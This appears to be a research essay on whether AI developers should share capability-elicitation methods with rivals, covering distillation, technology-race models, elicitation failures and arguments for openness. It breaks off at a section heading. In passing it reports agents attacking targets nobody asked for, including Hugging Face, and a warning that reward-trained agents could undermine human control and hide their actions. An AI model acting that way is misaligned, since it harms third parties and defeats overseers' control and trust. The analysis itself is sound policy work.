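In one project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, researchers translated about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used them to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The case comes from a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). Reuters found that this technique, called distillation, had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use.

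Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can reduce the computing needed for a broad set of abilities several-fold, and by more for narrow skills. A saving of that size would help a rival as much as a fairly strong elicitation method. Smaller student models perform worse, however. DeepSeek's R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) scored 72.6% and one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. Distillation also cannot fully replace the trial-and-error training through which models learn to reason in many different settings.

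US security agencies consider distillation central to Chinese AI development. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu AI) of extracting billions of tokens from American models. According to the agencies, the companies evaded regional restrictions and broke the developers' terms of use, and as a result built frontier models much faster and more cheaply. The agencies also say Moonshot trained Kimi K3 with data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

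Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US in July, according to AsiaOne. They said they were open to acting against theft of intellectual property but made no firm commitments. A US official called industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, describing it as one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that American developers have also built products on Chinese open models.

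T is short on either account, at least for abilities that customers can see. Blocking access to American models would lengthen T considerably if distillation is the main cause, but less if Chinese companies' own engineering matters more.

Distillation is less useful for copying a dangerous capability that customers cannot reach. A model that refuses to write attack code provides few examples of it, and a developer can keep its strongest model to itself. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain Kimi K3's weakness in cybersecurity. If this is right, rivals could be only weeks behind in a commercial skill and still need many months to find the method that brought out a dangerous one.

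### What developers' publication policies imply

Developers who keep research secret get less recognition for it and find it harder to recruit, so their publication policies are a clue to how much they think rivals would gain from the research. Anthropic's 2023 *Core views on AI safety* described the company's focus on releasing safety research. *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*, by Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues, reports that Anthropic rarely publishes capabilities research because it wants to avoid speeding up AI progress. The paper also reports that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, suggested that the industry's habit of publishing openly might have to end.

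Google DeepMind later tightened its publication rules for commercial reasons. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) excerpts a Financial Times report on a six-month embargo for "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher there said they could not imagine the company now publishing its work on the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The embargo's length suggests that DeepMind expects much of a paper's competitive value to fade within about six months, which is close to several of the lags in the table above. The embargo is weak evidence about the most valuable methods, since a company may never publish those.

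Secrecy can also cause leaks. Researchers at Zeki told Fortune that DeepMind's stricter rules may have made it less attractive to people who want to publish. If some of them leave for competitors, they take the knowledge that the rules were meant to protect.

Wasil and colleagues point out that a developer can release information later but cannot take it back. This is a reason to withhold the method details at first, while g, s and T are uncertain. Delay also has a drawback, because a rival that receives the method after releasing its own model can no longer use the method to decide whether to release that model.

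### Comparing areas

The same amount of detail can cause much more spillover in some areas than in others. The ratings below are rough judgements based on who would pay for each capability and how hard rivals are already working on it.

| Area | Commercial value to a rival | Likely T | What may remain after T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Little | Possibly long | Little |
| Cyberattacks | Considerable | Several months | Some extra revenue |
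| Long-running autonomy | High | Weeks to months | Some extra revenue |
| Automated AI research | Highest | Weeks to months | Extra research progress, which may grow |

In OpenAI's fine-tuning study, much of the gain in biology came from steps that a rival could take without being told how. Some methods might improve a product for legitimate biologists, but few customers want help with biological weapons, and developers try to stop their products from giving it. Product teams therefore have little reason to look for methods that elicit this capability, so T could be long. Learning such a method early would do little for the rival's business, but it would make the rival's model more dangerous if somebody stole it.

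Cyber methods are more useful commercially, because the skills for breaking into software also help to find and fix its flaws. Methods for long-running autonomy are useful in almost any product that works without supervision, such as coding assistants and research tools. The same demand keeps T short, because every leading developer is already trying to make its agents work for longer.

Automated AI research has high commercial value, and a lead in it may last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models are quickly getting better at work relevant to AI research, and that these abilities are becoming harder to measure. Rivals will therefore probably find many of the methods themselves, but a short T protects less here than in the other areas. A method that made research 25% faster and reached a rival only two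 months early would still give the rival half a month of extra progress, which it would keep.

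## Does learning about a competitor's capabilities make developers race harder?

A threshold notice shows a rival how far ahead the sender is, and it may also give the rival the means to catch up. In the invented finding, a rival whose own model completes 40% of the same cyberattack tasks can tell how far behind it is from the 70% score alone, but it would need the method details to learn how the sender reached that score.

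Most formal models of technology races cover only competitors' positions in the race. Their results differ on whether knowing these positions makes a race more dangerous, depending largely on how large a role luck plays and what a competitor can do once it has fallen behind.

### A race that the best performer always wins

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. The rules are simple:

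- Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum µ.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions).
- A team's score is c − s, so precautions slow it down. The highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s. Otherwise it causes a disaster.
- A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to every other team. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

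The letter e stands for enmity, which ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own choice. They did this for teams that know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's.

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by enmity (e), up to a maximum of 1. Suppose e is 1 and two teams have capabilities of 2.5 and 2.2. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, so the weaker team could score 2.2 by dropping all precautions. To keep its own score from falling below 2.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and accepts a 70% chance of disaster. If each team had known only its own capability (c), the equilibrium safety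 level would have been c/2, again up to a maximum of 1, and both teams would have taken full precautions.

Knowing the capability gap can also make a race safer. If the leader has a capability of 1.6 and its rival has 0.2, a leader that cannot see how weak its rival is chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. The leader takes no risk if it can see the gap of 1.4.

The table averages over all the capabilities that two teams might have, using the formulas in the paper.

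| Enmity | Highest possible capability (µ) | Risk if teams know no capabilities | Risk if each knows its own | Risk if both know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 3 | 0% | 8% | 16% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

In the top row, a team that knows only its own capability cuts corners if that capability is below 2. A team that cuts corners can win only if both teams are below 2, which happens in four races out of nine. The average risk in those races is one third, so the overall risk is 4/27, or 15%. When capabilities are public, the leader cuts corners whenever the gap is below 1, which happens in five races out of nine. The average risk in those races is 8/15, so the overall risk is 8/27, or 30%.

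The bottom row shows the reverse. When µ is small, precautions slow teams down a lot compared with the differences in capability, so teams that don't know each other's capabilities nearly always skimp on safety. If enmity is also low, public knowledge helps by revealing some of the races in which the leader is far enough ahead to be careful.

A developer that has just tested its model knows its own capability, so the last two columns matter most here. A threshold notice falls between them because the recipient can compare both scores, while the sender knows only its own unless the recipient replies.

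### Adding luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, kept most of these rules but let the weaker performer win some of the time. If two states have scores k₁ and k₂, the state with k₁ wins with probability:

exp(m × k₁) / (exp(m × k₁) + exp(m × k₂))

Here m is the decisiveness of the race, or how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. At m = 0, each developer is equally likely to win. A developer with a lead of 0.3 wins 57% of the time at m = 1, 86% at m = 6 and 95% at m = 10. As m grows without limit, the better performer always wins, as in the older model. The model represents how much the winner takes separately, through enmity.

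At very low decisiveness, cutting corners gains a developer almost nothing, so nobody does it. As decisiveness rises, private information is at first more dangerous than public information. In the main example, with enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, public information becomes the more dangerous of the two at m = 6. Openness therefore does more harm than secrecy only when luck plays a fairly small part.

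This happens because a close race between rivals who can see each other's capabilities quickly becomes less dangerous as luck plays a larger part in who wins. The leader has less reason to give up safety for a slight advantage when it may lose anyway. Secret races respond more slowly to luck. Much of their danger comes from states that know they are weak and gamble that their rival is weak too.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both dangers with the Cold War. In 1957 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted without proof that factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. In 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 long-range missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Credible disclosure might have prevented the build-up. The launch of the Sputnik satellite,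 by contrast, publicly proved a narrow Soviet lead, and the United States sped up its own programme and reached orbit about four months later. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common.

Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that a race is probably decisive if its participants expect rapid progress or feel certain about what the technology requires. The leading AI developers expect rapid progress, and their best models are only weeks or months apart. AI development therefore looks more like a close, decisive race than an early, uncertain one, so Emery-Xu and colleagues' model gives some reason to worry about revealing how far along each developer is.

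The 2013 model is not a strong reason to think that learning about a competitor's capabilities makes developers race harder. In a summary on the Effective Altruism Forum, Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that top AI companies regularly published capability results and still invested significantly in safety, contrary to what the model predicts. They also warn against relying too heavily on any single model, including their own.

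### When the loser can also cause a disaster

In the 2013 model, only the winner can cause a disaster. This assumption is unrealistic for dangerous capabilities, because an AI system that crosses a capability threshold can do harm even if its developer never takes the lead.

Emery-Xu and colleagues therefore add a number γ, the weight of the winner's precautions in overall safety. At γ = 1, only the winner's precautions count. At γ = 0.5, both sides' count equally:

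overall safety = γ × winner's safety + (1 − γ) × loser's safety

Lowering γ makes the race more dangerous whatever the states know about each other. A state's precautions still slow it down, but they now protect it less, because the other side's carelessness can also cause the disaster. Under the formula for states that know neither side's capabilities, with enmity of 0.9, lowering γ from 1 to 0.5 cuts each state's safety level by 45%, if that level started below the maximum.

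The weakest competitors become more careful, because their choices now matter even if they lose. Moderately strong ones become the most reckless, and they are more likely to win. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest encouraging strong competitors to take precautions, for example by sharing safety knowledge with the leader. With a threshold notice, knowledge usually flows the other way, from the leader to those behind.

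### When the notice also transfers the method

In neither model can one competitor raise another's capability, but the example from Armstrong and colleagues can easily be extended to allow this. Suppose two teams with enmity of 1 have public capabilities of 2.5 and 1.7. The leader chooses a safety level of 0.8, which leaves a 20% risk. If the leader then shares a method that adds 0.5 to its rival's capability, the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. The same method would have added no risk if the rival had started two points behind, because the gap would still be more than 1.

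Narrowing the gap can also remove a laggard's reason to take risks. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models states that can deploy a risky technology now or wait until they know how to make it safer. If the states are bitter rivals and the laggard is fairly capable, it deploys early because cutting corners is its best chance of winning, so catching up lowers the shared risk. If the rivalry is milder or the laggard is weak, it doesn't deploy the risky technology until it catches up, so narrowing the gap raises the risk.

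The results conflict because they rest on different assumptions about the developer that is behind. In the 2013 model with public capabilities, a team far behind cannot win even if it skips precautions, so it poses no danger. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a gamble by the team that is behind can succeed, but it can also end in disaster for both sides.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played rival companies for about ten rounds, choosing safe or unsafe development each time. Whoever had made the most progress at the end won. Falling behind led players to choose unsafe development, which supports the idea that developers who are behind take risks to catch up.

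*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes a similar game. A safe choice moves a company forward by 1 step and an unsafe one by 1.5. Unsafe development also earns more in every round, but it increases the winner's risk of a setback at the end. The setback harms only the winner, whereas a disaster in the race models harms everyone.

If companies behave like these players, revealing a developer's position in the race but not how it elicited the capability could be the worst combination, because a rival would learn that it was behind and get no help in catching up. However, volunteers in a short game are weak evidence about companies, and a rival that already follows public benchmarks may learn little about its position from a notice.

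### Disclosure in models from 2026

Several recent models deal directly with AI developers, and their results are generally more favourable to openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) assumes that each company gains from moving faster but bears only part of the danger this creates. With illustrative numbers, three racing companies get through a period of very rapid AI progress in 18 months. A common rule on how much they devote to research would extend that period to 69 months. Auditing safety without limiting speed, as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026 does, would not slow them down.

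Gan finds that the companies would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their capability findings completely and immediately. This shares methods as well as positions, but it has the opposite effect to the transfer in the worked example. In the 2013 model, evenly matched teams are the most dangerous because a team can still pull ahead by cutting corners, whereas nobody can pull ahead when every company publishes this way. A single threshold notice would not create those conditions, because the recipient could use the method and keep its own discoveries secret.

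*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can change how fast they develop AI at any time, while safety research advances at a fixed rate. If AI capabilities get ahead of safety, both companies risk a disaster that would end their profits. The companies race when that risk is low, but can hold themselves to the pace of safety research when it is high. At intermediate levels of risk, either outcome can persist, depending on what each company expects the other to do.

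Secrecy makes restraint harder in this middle range. If companies reveal new capabilities only when they release a model, one of them can race unnoticed until then. Its lead grows to L × (1 − g), where L is the delay before release and g is the speed of safety research as a share of full development speed. With a six-month delay and g = 0.5, the lead equals three months of full-speed work before its rival can respond. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could benefit from committing to reveal internal progress earlier, for example through an outside evaluator such as METR. Knowing a rival's position helps here because companies have time to react, whereas in the 2013 model each team chooses only once.

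Helping a rival catch up can also help reduce racing. When restraint works, the leader may pause until the follower catches up, and then both advance at the pace of safety research. A shared method could shorten that pause. But if the follower intends to keep racing, the leader gives up its advantage for only a temporary gain in safety. In one example with such a rival, the leader earns about 1.5% less by slowing down than by continuing to race.

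News that a rival has stopped may matter more than news of its capabilities. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, two companies advance until each stops for good, and each learns of the other's decision after a delay. If the delay is long enough, both may race until disaster strikes, because neither can count on its rival to respond in time. But faster news does not always help. When the companies trust each other only moderately, it can lead each to wait for the other to stop first. Stopping early becomes worthwhile again only when the news travels faster still.

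Proving one's position can also reveal secrets. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which discusses a race between countries, cites Coe and Vaynman's argument that this risk is a major reason arms-control treaties fail. The paper is fairly optimistic that countries could limit the risk for AI, for example by keeping the computers that train the most advanced systems separate from those that run military ones. A threshold notice carries a similar risk, because rivals need many details of the method to check the score it reports.

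### A notice that obliges rivals to pause

None of these models includes a notice that requires its recipient to stop. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), for instance, lets a frontrunner and its rival choose between racing and a moratorium, but each can race regardless of what the other does.

The closest model to a duty of this kind is Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* (2022), named after the agency that helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully. The laggard agrees not to pursue one dangerous technology, and in return the leader shares other discoveries. The agreement needs neither an outside enforcer nor perfect monitoring, because the laggard can start racing again if the leader stops sharing. When the rewards for winning are high, the agreement works only if the gap between the two is moderate, because a laggard that is very close would rather try to win and a leader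 that is far ahead has little reason to share.

Coordinated pausing differs in that the leader also has to stop, and the method it might share concerns the dangerous capability itself.

A binding pause would probably make a narrow gap less likely to lead developers to cut corners, since neither side could use the time to pull ahead. It would also delay a rival's use of the method in a new model. But if the pause also stops the rival's own search for the method, it only postpones the spillover. A rival that was four months from finding the method would still be four months away when work resumed, so receiving it would still save the rival four months.

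The prospect of a pause could also change what developers do beforehand. A developer that expects a notice from a rival might hurry to get ahead before it arrives, and one that is close to a threshold might delay the tests that would require it to send a notice itself. Developers would gain more by cheating on a full pause than on a slowdown. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company that races secretly for six months gains only three months on a rival moving at half speed. The company would gain all six months on a rival that had paused completely, and the shared method could help it use that time better.

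## What goes wrong if rivals are not told how the capability was elicited?

A developer can warn its rivals about a dangerous capability without telling them how it was elicited, which avoids giving them a better method. But the rivals may then fail to find the same danger in their own models, or they may suspect that the warning is a competitive tactic and carry on as before. Some researchers also argue that openness about capabilities speeds up AI development much less than critics fear.

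### Missing the same danger in another model

Suppose a rival's model would complete 60% of the cyberattack tasks in the invented finding if its testers had the sender's scaffold. With the testers' own scaffold, it completes only 35%. They conclude that the model is below the 50% threshold, and the company releases it with safeguards suited to a much weaker model.

How much the method would help to prevent this error depends on three probabilities:

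- **q** is the chance that the rival's model has crossed the threshold.
- **m** is the chance that the rival's own tests miss this.
- **n** is the chance that they miss it even with the shared method.

Sharing the method makes a rival less likely to release a dangerous model unknowingly. As an example with invented numbers, assume a 40% chance that the rival's model has the capability, and that the rival's tests would miss it 50% of the time without the method and 10% of the time with it. Sharing the method then reduces the chance of an unwitting release by 0.4 × (0.5 − 0.1), or 16 percentage points. The benefit is close to zero if the rival's model is clearly too weak to be dangerous, or so capable that any reasonable test would reveal the capability.

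Developers' own evaluations have sometimes greatly underestimated what models can do. In 2024, Meta elicited capabilities poorly in some cyber tests. Other researchers repeated one set of these tests with better elicitation and raised the score from 5% to 100%. The model still had no dangerous cyber abilities, but Meta's low score was not good evidence of that.

In early 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, and that the previous model scored 0.21. METR, which created the benchmark, had already got 0.51 from the older model. METR's elicitation therefore added 0.30, ten times the difference Anthropic measured between the two models. The same year, Google DeepMind reported about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then changed the figure to about 0.72 after counting several attempts instead of one.

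These are some of the worst known cases. Developers published too little about their methods for outsiders to work out how large the typical error was. The DeepMind case also shows that a large error can have a simple fix, since a rival could learn from one sentence that it should allow more attempts.

Testing has improved since then. OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss to look for its worst-case abilities before releasing it, and UK AISI now runs cyber tests with far larger token budgets. Policies have been slower to specify how much elicitation is enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer half marks on this point because its framework listed prompting, fine-tuning and tools but did not show that its testers would match a real attacker's efforts.

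Weak testing persists partly because thorough testing takes a lot of manual work. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), finding the best a model can do means working around incidental failures, which testers can do by hand for a few tasks but not for hundreds. Academic research has a similar problem. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), claims about a model's abilities typically leave out how the researchers elicited them.

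Even a leading developer can underestimate its models' capabilities. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, although METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low. Poor elicitation may not explain the difference, since two teams can interpret the same results differently.

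The leading companies are now probably less likely to miss a capability because of a basic mistake. Developers with smaller testing teams are at greater risk of this. Their models may also improve most from fine-tuning data, so the rivals that most need the method could also gain most from it.

### Reasons to distrust a notice

A company that receives a notice is asked to give up months of work on a competitor's word. Alaga and Schuett feared a dishonest pause by a leader, but a developer that is behind also has a motive for one. It could use the pause to raise money, buy chips and hire staff while the leader makes no progress. It could also keep working on any models the pause does not cover.

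A much broader proposal met similar suspicion in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in capabilities, first with outside evaluators working inside each company, then through coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally worldwide. He argued for this because AI had begun to speed up AI research, and because in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. He thought coordination would let developers take time for safety work without losing their commercial advantage.

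Critics saw that advantage as a reason for doubt. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the large companies' request for an antitrust exemption a ruse.

Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, reported for the Associated Press that the industry was divided over the proposal. Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind supported its general direction. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang said each company should set its own pace.

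Governments were also suspicious. According to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026), a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called the proposals "fearmongering", while President Trump objected that slowing down would let China catch up.

Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replied that the warnings are sincere. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company ties, more than half put the chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster at 10% or higher. Amodei was discussing the danger in 2013, before he worked in the industry. This is good evidence that companies did not invent the worry to sell products, but weaker evidence about the motive behind any single notice, because a developer can sincerely fear AI and still send a notice when a pause suits it.

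Knowing the method would remove some of this doubt. A rival could try it on its own model, and if the model crossed the threshold, the danger would be real whatever the sender's motives. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the rival's model might be weaker, the method might not transfer, or the sender might have exaggerated. In either case, nobody could verify the sender's own score without access to the sender's model.

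Musk has suggested a more direct check, letting competitors review each new model for a week or two. He argued that they have technical knowledge officials lack and an incentive to keep each other honest. They also have an incentive to find fault with a competitor's product, an incentive that an outside evaluator testing every developer would not share.

### Christiano's argument for openness

Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center, where METR began as a project called ARC Evals. In 2023, he argued in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* that evaluators should publish much more. He wanted them to share the tasks and results of evaluations, accounts of what AI agents did well and badly, and small improvements in agent design that are hard to separate from the results. For the invented finding, that would mean publishing roughly everything except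 the fine-tuning recipe.

The argument has six steps:

1. Better knowledge of capabilities reduces risk. Developers take too few precautions when they underestimate their models, and governments react mainly to evidence of what models can do. Christiano thought that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.
2. The same knowledge speeds up development only a little. The people pushing hardest for progress already know what models can do, and they are running short of chips, money and trained staff. New information mostly helps outsiders.
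3. Developers often find such methods independently. Several people discovered that models do better when they reason step by step within two months of GPT-3's release, and OpenAI staff had discussed the idea before training the model.
4. Some of the lost time comes back. If few people are working on agents, many easy improvements remain. Making them now leaves fewer for the day when investors pour money in. Christiano guessed that bringing AI progress forward by one day this way would give back about half a day later, and considered anything from 0 to 0.9 reasonable.
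5. The returned time is more valuable. Researchers can learn more about safety from powerful models than from weak ones, so he guessed that a day later on was worth about two in 2023.
6. Agents are a relatively safe kind of AI. They work in steps that people can read, so a developer can reach a given level of ability with a weaker underlying model.

Christiano's "wild guess" was that sharing information about capabilities does 5 to 10 times more good than the harm it does by speeding up AI development. He also argued that keeping the public uninformed could end in catastrophe, so he did not consider silence the cautious choice.

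The fourth and fifth steps can be combined into one formula. Bringing progress forward by one day has a net value of r × v − 1, where r is the number of days regained later and v is the value of each compared with a day now. Christiano's central guesses were r = 0.5 and v = 2, which give a net value of zero, so he was unsure whether faster progress on agents was good or bad overall.

| Days given back (r) | Later day worth 1 day now | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
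|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2 | −3 |

The last row is possible because, as Christiano noted, r can be negative. Speeding up every part of AI by a day brings powerful AI exactly one day closer, so r must average zero across all the parts. It is positive in neglected areas and negative in crowded ones, where speeding up progress by a day could bring powerful AI more than a day closer.

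### Which of Christiano's premises still hold

Agents are no longer neglected. Christiano compared billions of dollars for larger models with perhaps millions for agents, but Anthropic and OpenAI now sell coding agents as major products. By his reasoning, r should have fallen. It may not be negative, since in 2023 he put r for all software progress above zero. But if r is 0, the acceleration is a pure loss, however valuable later days are.

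Heavy investment also makes the acceleration smaller. METR's comparison of commercial and generic scaffolds suggests that one more scaffold might speed up a leading rival very little. Sharing it would then lose nearly a full day for each day of acceleration, but few days in total.

The premise about independent discovery has become stronger for scaffolds and computing budgets, because so many engineers are now looking for improvements. It is weaker for a fine-tuning recipe in an area with few customers, such as biological weapons. Even Christiano's own example, step-by-step reasoning, did not spread widely at first, though, because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique did not yet work very well. A rival may know of an idea for months without taking it seriously, and it would learn from a threshold finding that the idea works.

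The claim that agents are comparatively safe has become harder to defend. In 2023, Christiano described agents that chose each step because a person would approve of it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that developers now train agents to get as much reward as they can. He warns that this could lead agents to undermine human control and hide what they have done, and that recent incidents suggest the danger is more than theoretical.

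Time has also become scarcer. In November 2026, Christiano said in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there is about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence, meaning AI much better than people at almost everything, within a year if developers do not slow down. If he is right, the later days that he argued in 2023 were valuable have largely arrived, and a day regained next year could come too late to use.

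Christiano's first premise still looks sound. METR's disagreement with Anthropic about the July models suggests that even specialists can be unsure whether a model has crossed a threshold. But he expected much of the benefit to come from informing governments, researchers and the public. A confidential notice to two or three competitors would inform none of those groups, and would give the method to the people most able to build on it.

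The ratio of 5 to 10 leaves some room for error. If the benefit halved and the harm rose fivefold, the ratio would fall to between 0.5 and 1, and sharing would do more harm than good. Changes that large are plausible for a fine-tuning recipe that improves AI research, but much less plausible for a computing budget.

Christiano now seems to treat evidence and techniques differently. His September statement urges developers to share evidence about risk openly. In the November interview, he worried that the techniques for building very powerful AI would leak or be stolen, and wanted companies to pause progress on algorithms until they could protect their research secrets. Method details are both a technique and evidence for a finding.

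### Cotra's case for publishing evidence

Ajeya Cotra works at METR but wrote *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (September 2026) in a personal capacity. She argues that nobody has a settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies' safety claims are too vague to prove or disprove. She therefore concludes that outside investigators should look for new evidence, not just check what companies say, and should publish as much of it as possible.

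Cotra expects publication to bring three benefits. Companies would learn enough about each other's work to repeat it on their own systems. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join the discussion. Readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, which would make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one.

Cotra reports that AI companies learn from each other mainly through public documents, because sharing detailed information with a competitor in private is very hard, both socially and legally. Researchers at these companies tell her that they study rivals' papers and safety reports for practical ideas, but that the documents rarely give enough detail. A private programme for sharing evidence could in theory serve the same purpose, but she says people have tried this and found it very difficult.

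Cotra is well placed to know, although hers is one person's account. Other channels do exist. A former OpenAI employee quoted in *On closed-door AI safety research* (2025) said that breakthroughs tend to spread informally. The same post says that in March 2025 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability through the Frontier Model Forum. It is unclear how binding the agreement is. If Cotra is right about private sharing, even a signed agreement may produce few useful details.

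Secrecy also limits who can help interpret a result. In *Total research transparency would be nice*, Cotra (2026) recalls that for months, while companies were deciding what to remove from an earlier METR report, only a tiny group at METR could discuss the evidence. When others saw it, they raised many new points. Cotra thinks researchers at competing companies have perhaps the most relevant expertise, but she accepts that complete openness would wipe out extremely valuable intellectual property.

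### How much detail the benefits require

Cotra's examples of what companies want to learn are alignment training and monitoring, which make models safer. Elicitation methods can make models more capable, so her case for openness applies less directly to those methods. Similarly, *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a 2025 agenda for international cooperation, describes some research on assessing dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest but warns that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

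METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident suggests that outsiders can assess a finding and its evaluators without seeing the full method. METR explained its approach but withheld its prompts and code, and Cotra still thinks a careful reader could interpret the findings about as well as she could. If she is right, only a company that wants to repeat the work needs more detail.

Even that company may not need everything. In the example above, the shared method lowered the chance of a missed danger from 50% to 10%. If the computing budget and a general description of the tools would lower it to 20%, they would provide 12 of the 16 percentage points. The scaffold's code and the fine-tuning recipe would add only the other four, but would probably cause most of the spillover. These numbers are invented, and if a capability appears only after fine-tuning, the code and recipe could contribute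 more than the budget and description.

Spillover does more harm when timelines are short. Amodei believes that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. On the earlier estimate, a method twice as good as a rival's own would give that rival about two months of ordinary progress, which is a sixth of a one-year delay.

But more capable models also do more damage if a rival releases them without knowing they have the dangerous capability. Shorter timelines therefore make it more important both to tell rivals enough to test properly and to withhold whatever they do not need for testing.

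### Commercial motives for secrecy

A company that only wanted to protect its profits would also say that publishing would help its rivals. *On closed-door AI safety research* gives several reasons why a developer might keep even safety research to itself. It might want a reputation as the only safe company, an early lead in meeting future regulations, or to avoid drawing attention to a problem it cannot solve. The post calls this "safety hoarding", but suggests that most research goes unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as the work of writing up results.

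Driverless car makers are a clearer case. In a 2025 study by Sandhaus and colleagues, which the post describes, people in the industry said companies treated safety knowledge as a competitive advantage and were reluctant to share crash data.

Evidence on how openly AI companies publish their research is mixed. One OpenAI researcher said that the company publishes most of its work relevant to extreme risks, while a former colleague described resistance to publishing research that drew attention to such risks. Former DeepMind researchers told the Financial Times that the company had become wary of publishing papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look bad. Fear of spillover could justify caution about helping competitors but not about embarrassing results, because an embarrassing result need not contain a method that rivals could use.

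A company's redactions to outside reports can also suggest why it withholds information. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), Anthropic made no redactions to their October 2026 *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, although it had the right to veto the whole review. It did remove most of the key evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the grounds that the information could accelerate other developers. This pattern fits a real concern about spillover better than a general dislike of scrutiny. However, the misalignment review relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, so it may have contained fewer secrets. A company protecting its profits would also hide its best research methods first.

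The two motives for secrecy, preventing misuse and protecting profits, are easier to tell apart in some areas than in others. A company that withholds a method for eliciting knowledge about biological weapons is probably worried about misuse, since it would lose little money by sharing the method. But a selfish developer and a responsible one would both withhold a method that speeds up AI research.

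A developer's reason for withholding the method can be self-serving and still correct, so checking the reason may matter more than finding the motive. An evaluator that sells no models could read the full method and estimate how much of it a rival needs to test its own models. A developer worried only about spillover would lose little by agreeing, if the evaluator kept the method secret.

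## Does redacting the method protect it, and what does it cost?

Redacting passages from a document before sharing it more widely can keep a method from rivals if they cannot work out the missing part from the rest, but readers must then trust whatever depended on that part. An evaluator who has read the full version can reduce this problem by telling readers how much the cuts matter. Anthropic and METR tried this on a large scale in autumn 2026, with evidence about the speed of Anthropic's research.

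### METR's assessment of Anthropic

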